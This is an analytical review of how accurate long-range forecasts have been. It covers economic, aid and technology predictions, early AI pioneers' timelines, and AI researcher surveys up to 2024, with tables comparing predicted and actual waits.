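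Long-range forecasts need wide intervals to be well calibrated. In a random walk, the interval for a 25-year average is about one and a half times as wide as the interval for a 10-year average. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, gives a forecast of 1% for long-term interest rates, with a range from −1.7% to 3.7%. Such a range may be well calibrated, but it would be of little use to a government planning its debt payments.

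Choosing the wrong kind of model reduces accuracy much more than forecasting further ahead does. When Lunsford and West modeled wandering quantities as random variation around a fixed average, the median coverage rate of the forecast intervals was 13% at 10 years and 4% at 50. A long-range forecaster therefore has to know how a quantity behaves before projecting it, which usually requires a long record.

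### Predicted effects of aid programmes, 1 to 20 years ahead

Comparisons between horizons can mislead if people choose easier questions when they forecast further ahead. In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) found no clear relationship between accuracy and horizon in 743 forecasts that Open Philanthropy staff had made and scored about their own grants. One explanation he offers is that staff avoid long-range questions that look hopeless but attempt hard questions at short range, where more of the information already exists.

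The research organisation Rethink Priorities avoided this problem by forecasting the same outcome at several time horizons. Its researcher used eight randomised trials of programmes such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy in poorer countries, with results measured up to 20 years later. A statistical model predicted the later results from the earlier ones. For example, it could use either the first two years of data or the first six to predict the effect of deworming on income at year ten, giving horizons of eight and four years.

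To compare outcomes such as income and weight, the researcher measured every effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in the untreated group differ. After adjustment for question difficulty, the squared error grew by 0.0009 a year (95% interval −0.0013 to 0.0031), which is consistent with no growth. Without the adjustment, the estimate was 0.0026.

If squared error grew by 0.0009 a year, it would be 0.018 after 20 years, a third of the variance of the true long-run effects (0.054). At the upper end of the interval, it would be 0.062, more than that variance. So even under good conditions, the evidence is too imprecise to show whether the loss of accuracy over 20 years is modest or severe. Estimates over longer periods are even less certain. The time until a forecast should be discounted to a tenth of its stated value ranged from 68 years to more than 13,000, depending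 on how error was assumed to grow.

These trials measure how a known programme affects a known group of people, and the forecasts use data on that same group. So uncertainty probably grows more slowly in these forecasts than it does in fields where surprises are common.

### Technology: the quarrel over old predictions

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on opinion, and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate than longer-range ones. The work grew out of a 2012 study by co-author Carie Mullins for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting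 Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) stresses the work's practical lesson that a forecast needs a date, a measure and an event that somebody can check.

Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up study of long-range forecasts from Mullins, published in 2018, but advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. This can give strange results for forecasts of a quantity's value in a given year. For example, a 1977 forecast put the fuel efficiency of American cars in 2000 at 27 to 29 miles per gallon. If actual efficiency barely changes from year to year, a forecast that is off by one mile per gallon could count as decades early or late.

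His wider review gives several reasons, besides vague wording and missing probabilities, why old forecasts teach little. Most have no baseline to compare them with, such as a simple extension of the trend, so nobody can tell whether the questions were hard. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, because hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. Few studies could show what made one forecast better than another. The old exercises also may not resemble the forecasts people want to make now.

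Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that the record looks acceptable. He had asked the research group Arb to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories and not for being right. Arb collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions and rated how far each departed from conventional wisdom at the time. The table shows how many of the predictions made 30 or more years ahead were correct, among those Arb could judge right or wrong.

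| Writer | All predictions | Difficult ones | Difficult, about technology, with a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only uncrewed craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but he wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky rates Asimov's forecasting record as impressive, Clarke's as fairly solid and Heinlein's as poor. He concludes that forecasts of AI, which rest on far more work, deserve to be taken at least as seriously.

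Karnofsky's evidence has several of the faults that Muehlhauser listed. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The writers stated no probabilities, and Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no benchmark for a good hit rate. Only 18 predictions in the table's strictest column had a clear outcome.

A hit rate near 45% is also hard to interpret because even a writer who had given every prediction a 45% chance would have an average Brier score just under 0.25, about the same as someone who answered 50% every time. To tell whether the writer knew anything, we would need to know how often equally bold predictions by other people came true, which nobody has measured. Karnofsky is right that overconfidence and ignorance are different faults, but his figures cannot rule out ignorance.

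Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He worked from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found hit rates of 7% for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. An admirer of Kurzweil had claimed 86%, citing the same list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%. Because two graders can disagree by that much, comparing hit rates from different studies reveals little about how accuracy changes with forecast length. Luu also found people with better records, but he picked them from memory, which he admits may have biased the sample. They tended to know their subject deeply and learn from past mistakes, while the weak forecasters applied one big idea to everything.

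According to Karnofsky, other assessors found that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true about as often as false, while his predictions from the same year for 2019 were false almost three times as often as true. This fits a decline in accuracy with distance, though Kurzweil may also have made bolder claims about the later date.

Accuracy also varies by field. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that fewer than half of these forecasts came true in time, but about 80% of those about computers and communication did. Distance alone cannot explain the difference, because the deadline was the same for every field.

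### Which features help, and whether AI has them

The long-range forecasts that held up best concerned quantities that change slowly or have a long record. New declared nuclear powers are rare, and forecasters in 1997 could name most of the likely candidates. Lunsford and West could use a century and a half of data to learn whether a quantity returns to an average over time. Specialists also had an advantage where they knew what an outcome requires.

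AI capabilities mostly lack these features. The top score on the MMLU benchmark roughly doubled in three years. Lunsford and West used at least 48 years of data for every forecast, whereas MMLU has existed only since 2020. There is no agreed base rate for machines that match people at all work, and nobody knows what such a machine requires as well as physicists know what a bomb requires. In this respect AI looks more like border change than nuclear proliferation, which would suggest that expert knowledge adds little to long-range forecasts, though a comparison with only two subjects is weak evidence.

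Some inputs to AI are easier to forecast. Computing power has a long record of growth, which may be why Kahn and Wiener did so well on computers. But even when a trend is steady, the distant future is hard to predict because a small error in the estimated growth rate adds up over the years. Forecasters can also misread the trend itself. Luu describes how Kurzweil expected growth in computer performance to keep accelerating, at a time when semiconductor engineers widely expected the gains from smaller transistors to slow. Forecasting AI capabilities also requires predicting what systems can do with a given amount of computing power, which the long record of computer hardware does not cover.

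## Forecasts of AI made decades ahead, 1957 to 2015

Some of the founders of AI research also made its first long-range forecasts. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. They also expected a computer to write music that critics found beautiful, and most theories in psychology to take the form of "computer programs, or of qualitative statements".

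The chess forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Simon and Newell had predicted it would take ten years, and it took about 39 and a half. On a strict reading, the win might not count, because Deep Blue never held the title.

The other three are harder to grade. Simon and Newell did not define an "important" theorem, so it is clear only that their theorem forecast had come true by September 2026, when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. They also did not name the critics who would judge the music. Almost any theory in psychology could count as a "qualitative statement", so their fourth forecast could hardly fail.

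Newell and Simon based these forecasts on a handful of programs. The best known was the Logic Theorist, which they had written with J. C. Shaw to search for proofs in mathematical logic. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried from a textbook by Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead, and one of its proofs was more elegant than theirs. Simon's talk, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another that designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed music. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few such successes.

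### Simon, Minsky and Good on human-level machines

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 1985 as its target. But Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, dates it to 1960, which moves the target to 1980. Machines could not do all human work by either date and still cannot.

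Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant machines with fully human abilities. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and jobs that depend on meeting customers face to face. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's predictions about how people and computers would divide work have held up very well.

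Simon's forecast about jobs may have been sound, but he still expected machines to gain technical abilities far sooner than they did. He based the jobs forecast on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people keep the tasks where machines have the smallest lead over them. People can therefore keep some jobs even if machines are better at everything.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, made vaguer forecasts. In 1961, at age 33, he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which means by the mid-1990s if a generation is 25 to 30 years. Even if the problem were considered substantially solved in the mid-2020s, it would have taken nearly 60 years, about twice as long as Minsky predicted.

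A more famous forecast attributed to Minsky may have been invented. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of the robot it was about. Minsky later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take from four to 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of either man saying anything like this before 1977.

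The mathematician I. J. Good gave the clearest numbers. In 1959 he thought a useful artificial brain would probably be built within a century, and guessed that if so it would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years (1972 to 1989). Expressing the uncertainty as a ratio suits a date forecast, but the range was much too narrow. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine that far surpassed any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

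### Michie's 1972 poll

Famous quotations are a poor guide to what most researchers believed. Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI did not mention how long human-level machines would take. The earliest known survey is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie (1973) reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* and cautioned that they were samples of opinion, because there was no objective basis for forecasting AI.

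The poll asked how many years it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. According to Muehlhauser, 27% of respondents chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the poll offered no choices between 20 and 50 years, so some who chose 50 may have expected 35.

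The 27% predicted human-level AI too early. No computer matched an adult's intelligence by 2022, so the most popular answer, more than 50 years, was correct. That answer was easy to get right because it covered every date after 2022, whether the respondent expected human-level AI in 2030 or in 2500.

### Moravec and Kurzweil

After about 1973, few researchers treated human-level AI as a prospect for the next few decades. A search for individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992 found only three, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three forecasts estimated how much computing the human brain does, then extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year when machines would catch up. A 2020 forecast based on "biological anchors" was a more elaborate version of this calculation.

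Even a large error in the brain estimate moves the forecast date by only a few years or so per factor of ten. If computing power doubles every 18 months and the estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the forecast date is about ten years too early, because a hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings. The larger risk is that powerful hardware may not be enough. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) distinguish between progress that comes from steady work and money, which is fairly predictable, and progress that needs new ideas, which could take any length of time. They argue that a hardware forecast is valid only if the forecaster can show that AI needs no new ideas, and that forecasters often skip this step.

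In 1988, Moravec forecast human-level AI for 2010, but it had not arrived by then. The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on the growth of computing power, which he saw as part of a single accelerating trend that included biological evolution and earlier technologies. He has consistently predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to converse as a person would.

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made predictions for 2009 and 2019. Scorers have graded both sets, and the 2019 predictions did much worse. Most of the graded predictions described the world in a given year. A scorer can mark such a prediction wrong but cannot say how many years early or late it was without finding out when, if ever, it came true.

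### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a larger set of forecasts, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had gathered from literature dating from 1950 onwards. It contained 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range and using the stated year when the forecaster gave it a 50% chance. He left the date unadjusted if the forecaster predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one.

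The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. But 34 of the 95 (36%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala suspect that this distance is convenient because it is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career.

AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that predicted waits for AI were similar before and after 2000 and correlated only weakly (0.13) with the year of the forecast. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so this is weak evidence that people have always given the same answer. The six forecasts from before 1980 all predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance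 only 1.6% of the time.

A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is 20 years away. If someone thinks it has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, their median wait is 20 years. If a decade passes without it and they still believe the 3.4% figure, their median wait is still 20 years. The figure may be wrong, but moving the date back each year doesn't prove that it is, or that the forecaster is ignoring evidence.

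The collection of 65 forecasts is also unrepresentative. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Forecasts in public statements tend to give earlier dates for AI than surveys of similar people do. AI Impacts estimates the difference at very roughly a decade. It may arise because people with exciting forecasts are more likely to publish them.

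#### Do people predict AI within their own lifetime?

The "Maes–Garreau law" is the claim that people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for them to benefit. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts used another test of whether people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If they did, older forecasters would predict much shorter waits than younger ones. But the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

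#### Experts and non-experts

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. This finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. They seem to have misread a column recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert judgment. Experts who gave reasons for a forecast therefore counted as non-experts. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the forecasts again by occupation:

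| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working directly on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though some contain only a handful of people. Researchers who work directly on AGI are the most optimistic, perhaps because people who think it is close are more likely to choose that work. The table does not show which group is more accurate, because human-level AI has not yet arrived.

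Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had about the same spread of waits (the time between a forecast and the date it predicts) as the whole collection. They took this as a sign that recent forecasts had the same errors as the failed ones. AI Impacts objects that forecasts with short waits fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 one person predicted AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts would have failed, and half of those six would be 10-year forecasts, compared with a third of all nine. So if failed forecasts have the same spread of waits as the whole collection, recent forecasts must differ from old ones.

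### Surveys from 2006 to 2013

Public polls of AI researchers resumed in the 2000s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports results from a 2006 conference marking fifty years since the field's founding meeting at Dartmouth College. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 respondents said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. In 2009, 21 participants at a conference on AGI gave much earlier dates. Their median estimates of when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each milestone were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

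The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. They introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The later definition of HLMI is more demanding, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The table shows the median answers.

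| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 is the same as the median for attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 42% of the replies. The most cited authors had a median of 2050. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never" (4% of respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date), so the true medians are somewhat later.

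People who think human-level AI is a confused idea may also have ignored the poll. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

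A median of 2040 was about 27 years away, close to the distance that Armstrong and Sotala had found so popular.

### How far off the forecasts were

The table lists forecasts that have come true or whose predicted dates have passed. If an event has not happened, its wait is counted up to December 2026, so the error shown is a minimum.

| Forecast | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Error in years | Wait ratio |
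|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: chess champion | 10 | 39.5 | −29.5 | 0.25 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 10 | 69 or less | −59 or closer to zero | 0.14 or more |
| Simon, 1960: any human work | 20 | 66 or more | −46 or worse | 0.3 or less |
| Good, 1962: machines take over science | 16 | 64 or more | −48 or worse | 0.25 or less |
| Good, 1970: machine far beyond any human | 24 | 56 or more | −32 or worse | 0.43 or less |
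| Moravec, 1988: human-level AI | 22 | 38 or more | −16 or worse | 0.58 or less |
| AGI conference, 2009: third-grade exam | 21 | 14 or less | +7 or more | 1.5 or more |
| AGI conference, 2009: Nobel-level research | 36 | 17 | +19 | 2.1 |

The last two rows depend on judgment. An AI that scored 86.4% on MMLU's expert questions in 2023 could presumably pass an exam for nine-year-olds, and the Navier–Stokes solution seems comparable to Nobel-level research, though there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

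Every forecast in the table from before 1990 was too fast, and both from 2009 were too slow. The dates predicted in 2009 are still to come, so the older forecasts are better evidence of a bias. However, the older forecasts are among the most quoted of their time, and bold claims that fail tend to attract attention, so they may not be typical.

### Whether the early misses share a cause

One explanation is that early researchers generalised from a first success. A program had proved theorems in logic, so they expected programs to prove important new ones within ten years. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy", in which people see a simple program work and conclude that a useful, intelligent machine will follow. Simple programs often failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively.

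Chess made the mistake more tempting because early AI researchers believed that a machine that mastered it would have captured the core of human intelligence, according to a history Muehlhauser cites. Deep Blue later mastered chess but could do nothing else. In a recollection in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a chess expert says he laughed when he read about the chess program behind Simon's forecast, because he knew too much about chess to believe it.

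Early researchers also misjudged which tasks were hard. Michie explained in 1973 that a chess amateur can see how difficult grandmaster chess is, but nobody is an amateur at walking around or handling objects, because everyone has practised since childhood. The Apollo guidance computer could take a spacecraft to the Moon with a few simple equations, but a robot sent to the tobacconist would have to cope with locked doors, blocked stairs and bad weather.

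Forecasters also underestimated the hardware needed. In 1961 Minsky doubted that an IBM 704 computer with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than the 704.

Several forecasts don't fit the first-success explanation. Moravec did not generalise from a successful program, and his forecast was still too fast. Michie's respondents knew about the same early programs as Simon and Minsky, but their median forecast was 50 years.

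Some experts were sceptical from the start. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth meeting, said in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns might need a different type of computer from any that existed. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who described himself as no expert on computers, heard McCarthy's and Minsky's case for optimism at the same event but was unconvinced. In 1965 Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI methods, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Muehlhauser thinks a careful analyst with more than 40 hours to study the field would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

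Forecasters learned from the early failures, but their forecasts were still unreliable. The 2006 conference included every surviving participant of the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, and 81% of those who answered thought that full machine intelligence was more than 50 years away or would never come. If it arrives before 2056, they will have overestimated how long it would take.

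## Surveys of AI researchers since 2016 and the effect of question wording

Müller and Bostrom's poll had 170 respondents. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, is much larger and ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stay the same from round to round. Comparing the rounds therefore shows how researchers' forecasts changed as AI improved.

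### Who answers, and how the organisers ask

The organisers invite everyone they can reach who recently published at leading AI venues. They covered two conferences in 2022 and six venues in 2023. Grace explains in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to reply. In 2023 the organisers contacted about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (15%) responded. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people answered in December 2024, about 10% of those invited. The organisers analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people they had invited by mistake.

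The sample probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies because those companies now publish less. In 2023, researchers with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 11 years earlier than other respondents. A more representative sample might therefore have given slightly earlier dates.

The organisers tell respondents to consider when HLMI will be feasible, not when anyone will adopt it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

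They then ask for the timing in one of two ways. Half the respondents say how many years it will take before HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half give the probability that it will exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with consistent beliefs would describe the same curve either way, but the two halves gave very different answers in 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median replies:

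| Fixed probability: years until HLMI has this chance | Fixed year: chance of HLMI within this time |
|---|---|
| 10%: 5 years | 10 years: 10% |
| 50%: 20 years | 20 years: 30% |
| 90%: 50 years | 40 years: 50% |

Half the respondents estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by fixed years, and the other half estimated when it would reach fixed probabilities. The typical answer put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away in the fixed-year half and 20 years away in the other. After combining the replies within each half, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), got 34 and 17 years. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The organisers don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

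The organisers first fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. They then average the probabilities these curves give for each year. If one researcher gives a 90% chance of HLMI by 2050 and another gives 10%, the combined chance is 50%, though neither researcher gave that estimate. The published date is the year when the combined curve reaches 50%.

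Averaging the years directly would not work because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. In 2023, the median estimate of how long it would take before machines had an even chance of being able to do every occupation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

### How the dates moved

The table gives the year when each combined curve reaches 50%, for HLMI and for a separate question about automating all occupations.

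| Round | HLMI | Years ahead | All occupations | Gap between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

The results of the last round did not appear until September 2026, when the answers were already 21 months old.

The forecast horizon for HLMI shrank by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those years had elapsed, and researchers moved the expected date earlier by the other 19. Most of that shift came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The larger pool of venues does not seem to explain the shift, because Grace and colleagues found similar opinions at the old and new venues.

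The early end of the forecast moved much less. The combined curve reached a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. But researchers had become much more confident that HLMI would arrive by the middle of the century.

### Every task or every occupation

The organisers define "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Full automation should come no later than HLMI, because machines that can do every task better can also do every job made up of those tasks. Yet in 2024 the researchers' combined date for full automation was 56 years after their date for HLMI.

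The survey's definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task, but Sarma and colleagues describe it as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is close to Müller and Bostrom's definition. This description makes the gap look less strange than it is, because AI could easily match people in most professions decades before it does so in all of them.

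Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same paper, discuss several possible causes but say they do not know which is right:

- Only people who answered about HLMI were told to assume no major disruption to science. Some of those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters.
- Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult jobs may have pushed their dates back.
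- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

Disruption is unlikely to account for much of the gap. In the 2023 fixed-year version, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, but gave the automation of all occupations only a 10% chance within 50. If disruption were the whole explanation, researchers would have to see a roughly 80% chance of a disaster holding science back for decades.

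There is also some evidence against the explanation about physical work. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). Many respondents were evidently thinking about intellectual work, including their own.

Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for all occupations. But this calculation assumes steady progress, and each answer covers only one area of AI. The organisers would need to give both questions the same introduction and change one thing at a time to separate the explanations.

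### How much depends on the analyst

The way analysts turn thousands of answers into a curve also affects the result. Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data to find out which of the analysts' choices matter. He argues that the questions about tasks and those about occupations are essentially equivalent, so he combined them with equal weight. He also used the median probability for each year instead of the average.

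| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, median probability | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The organisers' own analysis gave 2116 for occupations, not 2110.)

Combining the questions puts the 50% date 26 years later than the figure for HLMI. The choice between average and median mainly affects the ends of the curve. At early dates, an average gives a lot of weight to a minority who are confident that AI will come soon, and at late dates to a minority who think it may never come. The average curve therefore rises sooner than the median curve but takes longer to approach certainty. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better.

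The combined result barely changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that matched every answer exactly, even though some of the gamma fits were very poor. A curve with two parameters usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

He also checked how other authors reported the survey. Of 20 works citing it, six gave only the date for HLMI (2047), one gave both that date and the date for all occupations (2116), and 13 gave neither. A reader of this literature would mostly have seen the earlier date without the later one.

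Adamczewski recommends reporting a range instead of a single date, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The range is a better summary, but the case for combining the two questions is weaker. If many people misread the question about occupations, including their answers makes the forecast worse. The combined date also falls in a period that neither question's answers pointed to. The range hides deep disagreement too, since a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%.

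### Milestones that have come due

The survey also asks about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song. A task counts as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could, in less than a year, build a system to do it. A task may therefore become feasible up to a year before anyone demonstrates it, which makes the predicted dates slightly hard to score. The table uses the date of the demonstration, so it slightly understates how late the predictions were.

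| Milestone and round | Predicted date | Date reached | Predicted wait (years) | Actual wait (years) | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program (2016) | 2024 | 2021 | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade (2016) | 2026 | about the end of 2022 | 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition (2016) | 2050 | late 2025 | 34 | 9.5 | 3.6 |
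| Prove theorems that top journals would publish (2016) | 2060 | by September 2026 | 43 | 10 or less | 4 or more |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish (2023) | 2045 | by September 2026 | 22 | 3 or less | 7 or more |
| Build a payment processing website from scratch (2023) | by 2028 | about 2025 | up to 5 | about 2 | up to 2.5 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker (2016) | 2022 | not by the end of 2023 | 5.6 | more than 7 | less than 0.8 |

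Several of the dates depend on judgment. OpenAI's Codex could write simple programs in 2021, and ChatGPT could write a good school essay when it appeared in November 2022. In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's Putnam, a notoriously difficult mathematics contest for university students. This was well above the best student's score. For the theorems, the table uses AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. A strict judge might choose a later date, because the full question requires a system to prove such theorems routinely and to choose them itself.

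DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016, shortly before the first survey. It had played many millions of games, far more than anyone could in a lifetime. The organisers therefore asked when a system would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played. The researchers' forecast was about 2034. No system is known to have met this condition, so the forecast cannot yet be scored.

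The forecast dates were too late for writing, coding and mathematics, and too early for laundry. Respondents in the 2016 round also expected robots to be able to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions by 2024, but robots missed that date. This fits Michie's point that physical skills are harder than they look.

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off, but any 43-year forecast from 2016 that has already come true must have a wait ratio of at least 4. If the researchers had thought the chance of success was the same each year, a median wait of 43 years would imply about a 15% chance of success within ten. One such surprise is only weak evidence that the forecasts were poor. The Putnam result was about as surprising, but both results probably came from the same advances in AI, so they are not independent evidence.

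The researchers' 2023 forecast for theorems is more troubling. They moved the date about 15 years earlier than in 2016, but it was still much too late. Their 22-year median implied about a 9% chance of success within three years, again assuming a constant yearly chance.

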